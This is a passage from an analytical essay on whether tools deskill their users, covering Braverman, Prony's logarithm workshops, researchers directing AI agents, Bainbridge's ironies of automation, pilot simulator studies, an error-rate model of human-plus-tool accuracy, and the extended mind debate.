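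The new system was faster, cleaner and safer, but hard to read well. An optimist can fairly call this reskilling, since operators replaced one skill with another in the same job. But the new skill did not remedy the lack of control that one operator complained of, comparing the work to riding a powerful horse while "someone is sitting behind you on the saddle holding the reins". Employers can use the same screens in two ways. If they give operators the data and let them act on it, the operators' skill has changed. If the data mainly inform a supervisor, the operators have lost the old skill and gained little use for the new one.

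### Polarization

Average skill can rise while many jobs get worse. Braverman illustrates this with a statistician who has one foot in the fire and the other in ice water and is comfortable on average. Polarization means that high-skill and low-skill work both grow while middle-skill work shrinks.

In 2003, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed an explanation for the pattern that does not depend on employers wanting to control workers. They classified tasks as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual. Computers follow rules, so they replace people in routine tasks of both kinds, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. They help people whose work calls for analysis or for dealing with others. Routine tasks have historically been concentrated in middle-paid jobs, whereas cleaning and caring for people are badly paid but hard to reduce to rules. Computerization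 should therefore reduce the share of jobs in the middle of the pay scale.

Economists have since found that the share of middle-paid jobs has shrunk in several rich countries. In many other countries, the pattern of wages and occupations does not match the prediction, and economists still dispute how much of the change is due to technology.

The model is closer to Braverman than its vocabulary suggests. He wrote that the capitalist division of labour separates workers into those whose time is "infinitely valuable" and those whose time is worth almost nothing. The two accounts differ on where routine tasks come from. In the economists' model, each task is either routine or non-routine, and computers take over the routine ones. But running a lathe in 1880 took a machinist's judgment to balance twelve variables, and it became routine because Taylor spent twenty-six years making it so. Where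 employers can turn judgment into rules by paying for enough research, a task stays non-routine only until someone finds that research worth the expense.

Something like polarization also happened long before computers. *Human capital formation from occupations*, which codes the job titles of more than 30,000 English working men between 1550 and 1850, finds that the unskilled share rose from 20% to nearly 40%, mostly at the expense of semi-skilled manual work, while the share of highly skilled workmen rose modestly. This is good evidence that Braverman was right about the direction of change during the Industrial Revolution. But job titles can only show which jobs became more common, not whether a weaver's work took more or less skill in 1800 than in 1600.

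### Job content and the mix of jobs

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the skill each job requires with the number of people who hold it. For example, an engineering works might employ seventy machinists, whose job takes three years to learn, and thirty designers and planners, whose job takes five. The average learning time is 3.6 years. The firm then buys automatic machines and writes detailed instructions, so that a machinist needs only two years. It keeps forty machinists and expands the design and planning staff to sixty. The average is now 3.8 years.

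Braverman would point to the machinist's job, which has lost a third of its training, while an optimist would point to the factory's average training, which has gone up, and both would be right. Gallie's 1991 study was useful partly because it looked separately at the mix of occupations and at changes in people's own work.

Neither measure shows what became of the thirty machinists who left. They might have retrained as planners, or the firm might have dismissed them and hired graduates. Taylor claimed that everyone moved up, with the labourer taking over simplified machining, which was better than digging, and the machinist becoming a foreman. If so, every individual gained skill even though every job below the planning office lost some. Braverman accepted that this could happen while industry was growing fast and drawing in farm workers who had no earlier version of the job to compare,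 but he thought it hid a long decline. When judging whether a tool did harm, the careers of the people who had the old skill matter at least as much as the average for the workforce.

### Human computers

Gaspard de Prony's production of logarithm tables in Paris, which Babbage described and Braverman retells, is an early example of a manager dividing mental work like factory work. The tables were too large for a few mathematicians to finish in a lifetime. Prony happened to open Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop and decided to manufacture logarithms the way Smith described pins being made. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into numbers and devised checks, and sixty to eighty others only added and subtracted.

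A table of squares can be made by addition alone. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, which grow by 2 each time. A person who starts with 16 and 7 and follows the rule "add 2 to the difference, then add the difference to the total" gets 25, then 36, then 49, without needing to know what a square is. Logarithms require more layers of differences, and fresh starting values at intervals, but the lowest-level work is the same. Babbage reported that nine-tenths of the people doing this work knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more. Other people checked the results, and a second workshop produced the same tables for comparison.

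Babbage foresaw that a calculating engine would make the largest group of workers unnecessary. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* argues that managers first divide work into simple steps, and that this division makes machines possible. Electronic machines eventually took over the work of calculation, and "computer" stopped being a job title.

Hardly any of Prony's adders lost a skill, because their work had never given them one, but a machine could take the jobs of people like them. The usual account, that nobody is worse off now that machines do the arithmetic, is based on people such as engineers, who calculated in order to do something else. It leaves out those who calculated for a living. Whether they were worse off depended on what other work they could find. The average skill of the people left in computation rose only because the least trained had gone.

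### Researchers who direct AI agents

Optimists reply that in science, AI reskills researchers, who stop doing the routine work and start directing it. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) gives an example. A single researcher used AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks, to study whether models can write mathematics questions for the SAT, the American college entrance test. The agents found and extracted 1,071 official multiple-choice questions, matched them to passages in open textbooks, wrote new questions of the same type and difficulty, and graded both sets on 24 criteria.

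An reports that the researcher's work moved from writing questions to specification, orchestration, verification and governance. Specification here means setting the constraints that the agents must follow, which are much looser than the specification of a logarithm table. The researcher spent most of the time setting those constraints, designing scoring schemes, building checks, recovering from tool failures and tracing where the data came from.

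The results show why these skills matter. The two AI graders gave the new questions slightly higher average marks than the official ones, but a criterion-by-criterion test found only 9 to 12 of the 24 criteria equivalent. The new questions fell short in depth of skill, in how much thinking they demanded and in how well their difficulty matched the target. A researcher who looked only at the averages would have concluded that the machine's questions were as good as the experts'.

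The study is thin evidence for reskilling, though. It is one researcher's account of one project, with no comparison to a researcher working without agents and no measure of anyone's skill. AI had also begun to take over some of the new work. An lists designing the scoring scheme among the researcher's main activities, but an AI system drew up the 24 criteria on request, and the two models that wrote the questions also graded them. Supervising can itself contain routine steps, and the Babbage principle implies that these will be split off and given to whatever does them most cheaply.

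Braverman's two questions distinguish the cases better than the word "reskilling" does. An's researcher chose the tools, set the aim and kept the records, much as an engineer chose a calculator. The people who used to write test questions for a living did none of these things. If a university or a company redesigns a laboratory so that a few senior people direct agents while the posts below them disappear, the average skill of the remaining staff will rise, as it did in the engineering works. That average would exclude early-career researchers, who used to learn by doing the work that the agents now do.

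### When the AI proposes the hypothesis

Taylor took conception away from machinists and gave it to planners. AI tools that only execute, such as a program that extracts questions from documents, leave conception with the researcher, but some newer systems take that over too. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, use the term "AI scientist" for a system that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and runs whole studies with minimal human supervision. They expect the cost of producing one more hypothesis to fall towards zero.

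A scientist who uses such a system may still do some of the conception. Conception in science includes deciding what is worth finding out, thinking of possible answers and choosing which of them to test. A system that produces fifty hypotheses about a disease has taken over the second of these. A researcher who picks one and can say why it is more promising than the rest is still doing the third, as they would be if a colleague had suggested it. If the researcher picks the top hypothesis because the system ranked it first, the system has taken over the third as well, and the remaining work resembles Schmidt's, which was to carry out what others had planned.

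Tomašev and colleagues would like AI scientists to help choose which hypotheses to test, for a practical reason. Ideas may become easy to generate, but testing them will remain expensive. Models can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone has to make and measure each one before anyone can rely on it. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug has roughly doubled every nine years. They conclude that an autonomous system must be able to judge whether a hypothesis is worth the money. They also accept that some outcomes cannot be compared on a single scale of economic value, so a person would still have to decide, for example, whether a treatment for a rare disease matters more than a better battery.

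This division might work well. A mathematician in Prony's top group also left most of the work to others, and nobody would say he had been deskilled. He had chosen the formulas and could explain them, and the people who checked the results could follow the steps. A machinist with enough time and a cooperative foreman could likewise have learned to read the tables Taylor's planners used. But when a model proposes a hypothesis, the researcher and the company that built the model may both be unable to explain the reasons behind it. Tomašev and colleagues count opacity among the present limitations of AI scientists.

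In a laboratory where hypotheses cost almost nothing and tests are expensive, whoever allocates the instruments and the budget would decide what to investigate, regardless of who or what came up with the idea. Senior scientists already hold much of that power, and funders hold the rest. Junior researchers have traditionally been able to win some of it by having better ideas than their colleagues, but that becomes harder when the system can supply hundreds more within hours.

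## The ironies of automation: why a better tool can leave a weaker supervisor

Plant operators and airline pilots have spent decades watching machines that usually do the work well, and a scientist who directs AI agents does the same job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong in it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where automatic controllers keep variables such as temperature and pressure steady. Her conclusion is a problem for the calculator objection because it implies that a more reliable tool can leave its users less able to cope when it fails.

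### Taking over and keeping watch

Engineers automate a plant partly because they regard the operators as inefficient and unreliable. Bainbridge points out that the engineers then leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly monitoring the plant and taking over when something goes wrong.

An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. This timing fades without use, so someone who ran a plant by hand for ten years and then watched a controller for five may handle it like a novice. People usually have to take over because of a fault, when the plant is behaving strangely and takes more skill to run than on an ordinary day.

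Knowledge fades as well. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, who were losing their skills, and that the next generation could not be expected to have those skills at all. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which nobody can do in an emergency.

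Experiments on vigilance show that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers make operators write readings in a log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

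One of Bainbridge's arguments would hold even for an operator whose skills had not faded. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but the company still asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot retrace the computer's reasoning as fast as it runs, and can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable. If human judgment was too weak to make the decision, it is also a weak basis for accepting or rejecting one. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task".

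She ended her discussion of training with the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. A plant that raises alarms all day keeps its operators in practice at no extra cost. Her five-page paper relies more on reasoning than data, but aviation researchers have since tested its claim about lost skills.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

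Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The aircraft's autopilot moves the controls, and its autothrottle sets the engine power. If the pilot steers by hand, a display called the flight director shows which way to move the controls. A flight management computer follows the whole route, and an alerting system reports failed instruments. The researchers removed these aids in various combinations and counted errors large enough to matter in service, such as straying more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

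The pilots' hand-flying held up well, though only two of the sixteen ever practised flying by hand without the flight director. During the arrival, they missed five of 48 altitude assignments flying that way and one of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Partial automation could lead to more errors than none. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and autothrottle on, and in 2 of 32 without them.

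The pilots' thinking skills were in worse shape. The researchers asked them to navigate with older radio beacons instead of the computer, something none of them ever practised. Fifteen of the sixteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point where a pilot who cannot land must abandon the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

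The researchers also secretly switched off the alerts and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all sixteen pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, and twelve strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, fifteen followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off four times or more. The pilots were much better at noticing a failure than at working out what had failed. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

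An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds wandered from the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation between them. Casner and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that pilots keep the skill if they follow the computer's work closely and lose it if their minds wander, but pilots with weaker skills might also be the ones whose minds wander.

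The study had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, and no earlier scores for its sixteen pilots. It shows that their thinking skills were weaker than their hand skills, but not how far either had declined. A 1971 experiment, which the researchers used as a model, partly fills that gap. Its pilots trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. Their hand skills survived, but their memory for procedures and their sense of position had deteriorated significantly.

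Recent practice matters for manual skills too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a hand-flown approach better than total flying experience did.

### What regulators did

In 2013 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration cited a rise in handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand both in training and on ordinary flights. Three years later, as Gan and Gan recount, the government's auditor found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots kept their manual proficiency and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand. American airline pilots must also have made three takeoffs and landings in their type of aircraft within the past 90 days. That rule probably does more for hand skills than for the navigation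 and diagnosis that went wrong in the simulator.

Nuclear regulation is stricter. A licensed American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts at the controls every quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. Both industries count practice, but the reactor rules come closer to checking whether it has worked.

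### The ironies applied to AI

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to AI. She is a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people keep track of complex, changing situations. Her "automation conundrum" is that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over in time. She cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. The count cannot show that automation did more harm than good, because it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

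Endsley adds five ironies specific to AI. The first is that AI is still not very intelligent, so people will have to make up for its shortcomings. The other four are reasons they will struggle to do so. A system that keeps learning also keeps changing, so the user's understanding of it goes out of date. Users of a capable system are poor judges of how much they have stopped noticing. In one survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed the car's autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, and 45% reported becoming more complacent. Biases from the training data can stay hidden even from the developers. Finally, fluent prose removes the cues people normally use to judge how far to trust information, such as its source and age.

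Her remarks on AI's intelligence describe the ChatGPT of early 2023 and are now badly outdated. Progress since then does not refute the rest of her argument, because by her own rule a more capable system should make its users less watchful.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of people using AI to write and program. Like the GitHub Copilot users in Appiah's essay, these people had moved from producing work to evaluating it, and some programmers compared the job to proofreading. In one experiment, programmers with Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and they were no faster when they did finish. Because they had not written the code, they could not use their intuition about where a bug might be. The results on speed come from early versions of the tool and may no longer hold. But even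 a much better model produces code that its user has not thought through, so the user is like an operator who arrives in the control room after the alarm has gone off.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, tested how long vigilance lasts. Thirty-six programmers each did six short tasks with an AI coding agent, whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. The programmers caught 28 of the 71 hidden defects overall. They caught 12 of 24 when the hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but its size is very uncertain because those eleven attempts came from only six people. An interviewee in the preliminary study described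 the same decline in attention: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The tasks left to people are not all equally at risk. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) distinguishes judgment, which is knowing what one wants and what would count as success, from the ability to verify output, and predicts that mainly verification will erode without practice. The simulator results fit this, since the pilots still knew they wanted to reach the runway, but many lost track of whether they were on course.

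### When the tool still wins

A supervisor can get much worse at supervising while the person and the tool together still do better than the person used to do alone. Whether this happens depends on three numbers. Let *u* be the share of problems that a competent person gets wrong without the tool, *p* the share that the tool gets wrong, and *d* the share of the tool's errors that the user catches and corrects. The errors that get through are *p*(1 − *d*), so the tool wins as long as

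*p*(1 − *d*) < *u*.

Suppose that a person working alone gets 5% of problems wrong (*u*) and the tool gets 1% wrong (*p*). In a thousand problems, the person makes 50 mistakes and the tool makes ten. A user who catches 80% of the tool's mistakes lets two through, an error rate of 0.2%. After years of reliance, the same user might catch only 10% and let nine through, an error rate of 0.9%. That is more than four times as many errors as before, but still over five times fewer than the person would make alone. Because *p* is below *u*, using the tool would be more accurate even if the user caught nothing, so the calculator objection fully holds in such cases despite the user's weaker supervision.

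Suppose the user takes on unfamiliar problems, on which the tool is wrong 8% of the time. A user who catches 10% of its errors lets through 72 per thousand problems, or 7.2%, and would have done better without the tool. At the old detection rate of 80%, only 16 would have got through, and the user would have done much better with the tool. The break-even value of *d* is 1 − *u*/*p*, which is 37.5% here. Detection skill therefore determines whether the tool helps only where the tool errs more often than a person would. But people may be least careful in those cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that experts over-rely on AI especially when they are slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer works in a new language.

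Even when *p* is small, using a tool can lead to worse results if people are already very good at the task. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes experiments by Linda Skitka and her colleagues in which operators with a "very reliable but not perfectly reliable" aid did worse than operators without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag and followed it when it was wrong.

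Most people's work mixes familiar and unfamiliar problems. With the numbers above and the weakened user, the combined error rate is 1.5% if a tenth of the problems are unfamiliar, and reaches 5% only when about 65% are. So on average, using the tool is clearly better. The user would do even better by using the tool only for the familiar problems, but that requires being able to tell the two kinds apart and having kept the skill to solve the unfamiliar ones.

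The value of *u* needs care too. A user who has relied on the tool for years might now get 12% of the unfamiliar problems wrong alone, which makes the tool's 7.2% look like an improvement. By this measure, a tool looks better the more skill its users have lost by relying on it, which is also the problem with the colonoscopy figures. The fair comparison is with a person who has stayed in practice. But that person may also find unfamiliar problems harder, and if their error rate on them is 10%, the tool's 7.2% is a real improvement.

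### Shared errors and expensive ones

The inequality treats every mistake as separate and equally bad. People working independently make different mistakes, so they can find them by comparing results. If ten laboratories answer the same question, each with an independent 5% chance of getting it wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong is about three in a million. If all ten use the same tool, with *p* at 1% and *d* at 10%, each laboratory's error rate falls to 0.9%, but the chance that six or more are wrong rises to about one in a hundred, because each tool error affects all ten laboratories.

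The calculation makes the unaided laboratories look better than they are, because people who share textbooks and data also share mistakes, as the compilers of logarithm tables did. It also leaves out the value of a dissenter. If each of the ten laboratories has a 10% chance of catching the tool's error, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, and the error may then come to light if the others listen.

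Some errors also do more harm than others. In the familiar case, uncaught errors remain in 0.9% of problems with the tool and 5% with a person, so the tool stops being worthwhile if its average uncaught error does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a person's. That could easily happen if users catch the small slips and miss the fundamental errors.

When failures are rare but serious, we must also decide whether to judge a system by its average performance or its worst. Gan and Gan built an economic model of an organisation that uses both an automated checker and human reviewers to find errors. The organisation pays for the reviewers' training and bears the full cost of every missed error, so it has no motive to be careless. A better checker leaves fewer errors for extra human skill to prevent, so it makes sense for the organisation to spend less on training.

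In their illustration, an organisation with a mediocre checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first breaks down. With an excellent checker, it detects 99.3% and 21.5%. The organisation starts rebuilding at once, and after ten periods the gap between the two has shrunk to six percentage points. Averaged over a long history that includes breakdowns, the organisation with the excellent checker misses fewer errors (8.8% against 15.0%), but during the breakdowns alone it misses more (41.3% against 23.0%).

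These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, not from measured failure rates. They also assume that the checker and the reviewers can substitute for each other, whereas some tools make an expert more valuable. Within those limits, the model shows that a better tool can improve the average result while making breakdowns worse, even if nobody is complacent. An organisation that cannot tolerate severe breakdowns can require reviewers to catch a minimum share of all errors during any breakdown. In the illustration, setting that minimum at half adds about 15% to the cost of the system with the excellent checker and nothing to the system with the mediocre one.

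### Drills, simulators and dispensing with the supervisor

One reply is that people can practise. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them simulators if managers found that idea laughable. Appiah proposes regular workplace drills in which people must challenge the machine. Gan and Gan suggest testing people who check an AI system's output by planting known errors in otherwise verified work. They would score false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

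Drills can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies for unfamiliar trouble. She also warned against making the real computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. This suggests planting errors in tests rather than in live work. Practice also costs money. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that keeps a worker engaged even though the AI does better alone, giving up output now to build skill for later. A firm whose competitors skip this expense will be tempted to skip it too.

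Postponing training until the tool fails doesn't solve the problem. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help. A team that starts exactly at the required level falls to 73% of it before help arrives. To stay adequate throughout, the team would have to start about 37% above the required level.

We don't yet know whether occasional refreshers are enough for people who work with AI, or how often they would need them. Cash, Kelly and colleagues, in *Is AI making us stupid?*, list both as open questions. They expect the damage to be limited to the skills that people hand over, because basic abilities such as attention and working memory seem hard to improve or impair. If that is right, a person who loses a skill this way should still be able to relearn it.

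A bolder reply is that a good enough tool needs no supervisor. If *p* is below *u* on every kind of problem, including strange ones, drills waste money. Bainbridge partly agreed. Some reactor failures develop within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond, and she thought such plants needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

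*p* is hard to determine because doing so takes an independent source of right answers, as with logarithm tables. A good record on familiar problems is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones, where the inequality no longer favors the tool. Dismissing the supervisors may also remove the people who would have noticed a change in the tool's error rate. So the reply works for tools whose accuracy somebody has independently established over the whole range of their use.

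### Why the calculator largely escapes

The pocket calculator is such a tool, and it avoids most of the other problems Bainbridge describes. A plant or an aircraft keeps going while its supervisor works out what has gone wrong, but a calculation can wait. Calculator users do not have to watch for rare events, since they look at the display only when they have asked for something. Most failures are obvious because the screen goes blank, and the user can borrow another calculator. The error rate also stays very low on unfamiliar sums, since numbers that nobody has ever multiplied are no harder for a calculator than any others. Because *p* is so far below *u*, using the calculator would be better even if users caught none of its errors.

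Calculators also take over a different part of the work than cockpit computers do. The pilots in the simulator kept their hand-flying skills despite little practice, but struggled with navigation, which the flight management computer normally did for them. An engineer with a calculator still decides what to calculate, and so practises that decision with every sum. A researcher who has an AI system plan the analysis loses this daily practice and will have to get it some other way.

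## The extended mind: is the skill lost or only moved into the tool?

The studies of pilots and programmers treat the person and the tool as separate, so a skill that the tool takes over counts as lost. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a tool can be part of a person's mind if it is closely enough tied into their thinking. Defenders of the calculator objection can use this to make a bolder argument, that if the calculator is part of the engineer, the engineer can still multiply and has lost no skill.

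Clark and Chalmers start from the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. A player can turn a shape in the imagination, which takes about a second, or by pressing a button, which takes about three tenths of a second including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that turns the shapes as fast as the computer does, and they expect readers to agree that its work would be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and they see no reason to treat it differently just because it lies outside the skull.

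### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there, and the natural explanation would be that he had a false belief, although nothing in his brain would be different.

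Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook count as part of his mind. He consults it constantly and rarely acts without it when it is relevant. He can easily get at the information in it. He automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, which is why it is there. They are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. Short interruptions in access don't matter, because Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, but Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps either. Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of these criteria, though they thought that some files on a person's own computer might meet them.

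Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing what a mind uses with what it consists of. One of their papers opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replies that no single neuron thinks so either, and that the question is whether the pencil belongs to a larger system that does. Adams and Aizawa also argue that ink marks have meaning only because people agreed on it, whereas thoughts have meaning by themselves. Clark answers that people can also think with conventional symbols in their heads, as when they picture a Venn diagram.

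Robert Rupert points to features of human memory that notebooks lack. People remember a pair of words better if they made up the link themselves, and an old association gets in the way of a new one. A science that grouped notebooks with memories would explain little about either. He prefers the view that thinking is *embedded*, meaning it depends heavily on its surroundings but does not include them. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, embedded and extended-mind theorists differ in that only the latter count parts of the environment as literal parts of the mind. Clark and Chalmers have a partial answer to Rupert in Lucy, an imagined friend of Inga's whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. Lucy recalls things inefficiently but still believes them, so the details of how a memory works do not seem to decide whether it holds a belief.

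An engineer who has forgotten long division will divide well with a calculator and badly without one, whether Rupert or Clark is right. But if Rupert is right, the defender can no longer say that the engineer still has the skill.

Kim Sterelny's objection has more practical weight. Other people can reach notebooks and other shared resources, and they sometimes gain by misleading us, so a sensible user has to stay on guard in a way nobody needs to with their own memory. Clark and Chalmers point out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility does not deprive her of her beliefs. That seems right, but few surgeons have a motive to alter somebody's memories. How far Sterelny's objection applies to a tool depends on who can change it and what they would gain.

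### What it takes to know

If Otto's notebook has the wrong address, he still has a belief about where the museum is, but he doesn't know where it is. The calculator objection is about reliable tools, so the more relevant question is whether a person can know something by using a tool. *What 'Extended Me' Knows* (Clark, 2015) discusses Duncan Pritchard's view that a true belief is knowledge only if it comes from the believer's own cognitive ability. In Pritchard's example, a man called Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer. A hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match it, so Temp is always right, but he does not know the temperature. Clark compares this to admiring a darts player and then finding out that the darts steer themselves.

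For Pritchard, a tool can give its user knowledge if it is reliable and *cognitively integrated*, meaning that it fits into the user's wider habits of thought so well that the user deserves significant credit for getting the right answer. The standard is not high. Jenny gets off a train in a strange town and asks the first person she meets for directions. She learns the way, provided she would not have asked an obvious tourist or believed an absurd answer. Clark similarly improves Temp's case by supposing that the helper takes Wednesdays off. Temp notices that his plans go wrong on Wednesdays and stops trusting the thermometer that day, so he deserves some of the credit for being right.

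Scientific instruments raise the same question. We accept that people gain knowledge through telescopes and microscopes. Palermos, in *Belief-Forming Processes, Extended*, sees this as a threat to the view that knowledge must come from the knower's own cognitive system, unless the telescope can be part of that system.

Pritchard's condition guards against an absurd result. Seneca mocked Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman with a bad memory who bought slaves who knew Homer and other poets by heart, and believed that he therefore knew the poems himself. An acquaintance suggested that he take up wrestling, since his slaves were so fit. Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* uses the story to discuss who deserves the credit for knowledge if thinking extends into tools. Its title suggests that Sabinus was partly right. But a student who hands in a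 chatbot's essay looks more like Sabinus than like Otto, who wrote his notebook himself.

Pritchard gives Otto credit for noticing that his memory was failing and for adopting the notebook on purpose. Clark objects that this makes the notebook something Otto attends to and manages, whereas people seldom attend to their own memory. Managing the notebook more carefully earns Otto more credit for what he gets out of it, but also makes it look less like a part of him.

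Clark replies that the managing need not be conscious. On the theory he favours, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and gives more weight to sources that have proved dependable. A driver in fog relies less on sight without deciding to. Someone who has used a tool for years may likewise grow wary of it where it is unreliable, without ever thinking about its reliability. According to a review of *Extended Epistemology*, Pritchard has since made a similar concession, holding that a child can gain knowledge through night-vision glasses without reflecting on them.

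### The table and the calculator

A logarithm table meets these conditions only in part. Engineers kept the book within reach of the desk, though Clark and Chalmers illustrate constant availability with an engineer who has a slide rule hanging from his belt. Looking up a number was slower than remembering one, but Lucy is slow too. Users accepted the entries without checking them. The condition of past endorsement fits badly, because Otto wrote every line of his notebook, while people who bought a table had endorsed the book without ever considering whether 0.3747 belongs beside 2.37. Sterelny's worry about shared resources hardly applies, since everyone with the same edition saw the same number, a reader who found a misprint could warn the rest, and nobody stood to gain from a false logarithm.

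The calculator is a better candidate for being part of the mind. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers asked what would follow if people always carried one, and now that they have phones, people normally do. The philosopher Brie Gertler, summarising their argument, describes a calculator that a person always keeps clipped on and uses consistently, so that it may be part of that person's system for processing information. It extends the person's processing rather than their beliefs, since nobody believes anything about 2.37 × 48.6 before working it out, so it hardly matters whether the user endorsed the information in the past. Clark's idea that users unconsciously track a tool's reliability also fits the calculator, because wrong answers to everyday sums tend to show up quickly, in a bill that doesn't add up or a shelf that doesn't fit. A user who has seen hardly any has good reason to stop paying attention.

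If a skill can move into a tool, multiplication has moved into the calculator. But a skill can only move into a tool that exercises it. The calculator does not estimate, so anyone who has stopped estimating has lost that skill rather than moved it into the tool. Similarly, the pilots in NASA's simulator had arguably moved navigation into the flight management computer, but not the skill of working out which of several instruments has failed, and they were bad at it.

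The claim that skills only move also appears outside philosophy. *No, AI won't deskill students*, carlolc's 2026 post about the University of Chicago's decision to give all its students the AI model Claude, argues that skill moves to wherever someone still needs it. It reasons that if the AI isn't good at a task, students still need the skill, and a marker who recognises bad work will make them learn it. If the AI is good at the task, the post argues, they don't need the skill any more than they need long division. The post makes exceptions for things best learned early and for emergencies, when people need a skill sooner than they could learn it. Its argument depends on somebody being able to tell whether the AI is good at the task, which is easy for long division and much harder for a literature review.

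A reader replied to the post that we should ask which abilities survive when the arrangement of people and tools changes, rather than what the isolated person can do. This is a better question than whether a skill is lost or moved, because researchers can measure the answer, as they did with the pilots. Clark and Chalmers make a similar point when they write that an extended system's competence will drop if we remove its external part, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain."

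The extended mind view offers a defender of the calculator objection less comfort than they might hope for. If the tool is part of the person, taking it away is a kind of injury, and Clark and Chalmers accept that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

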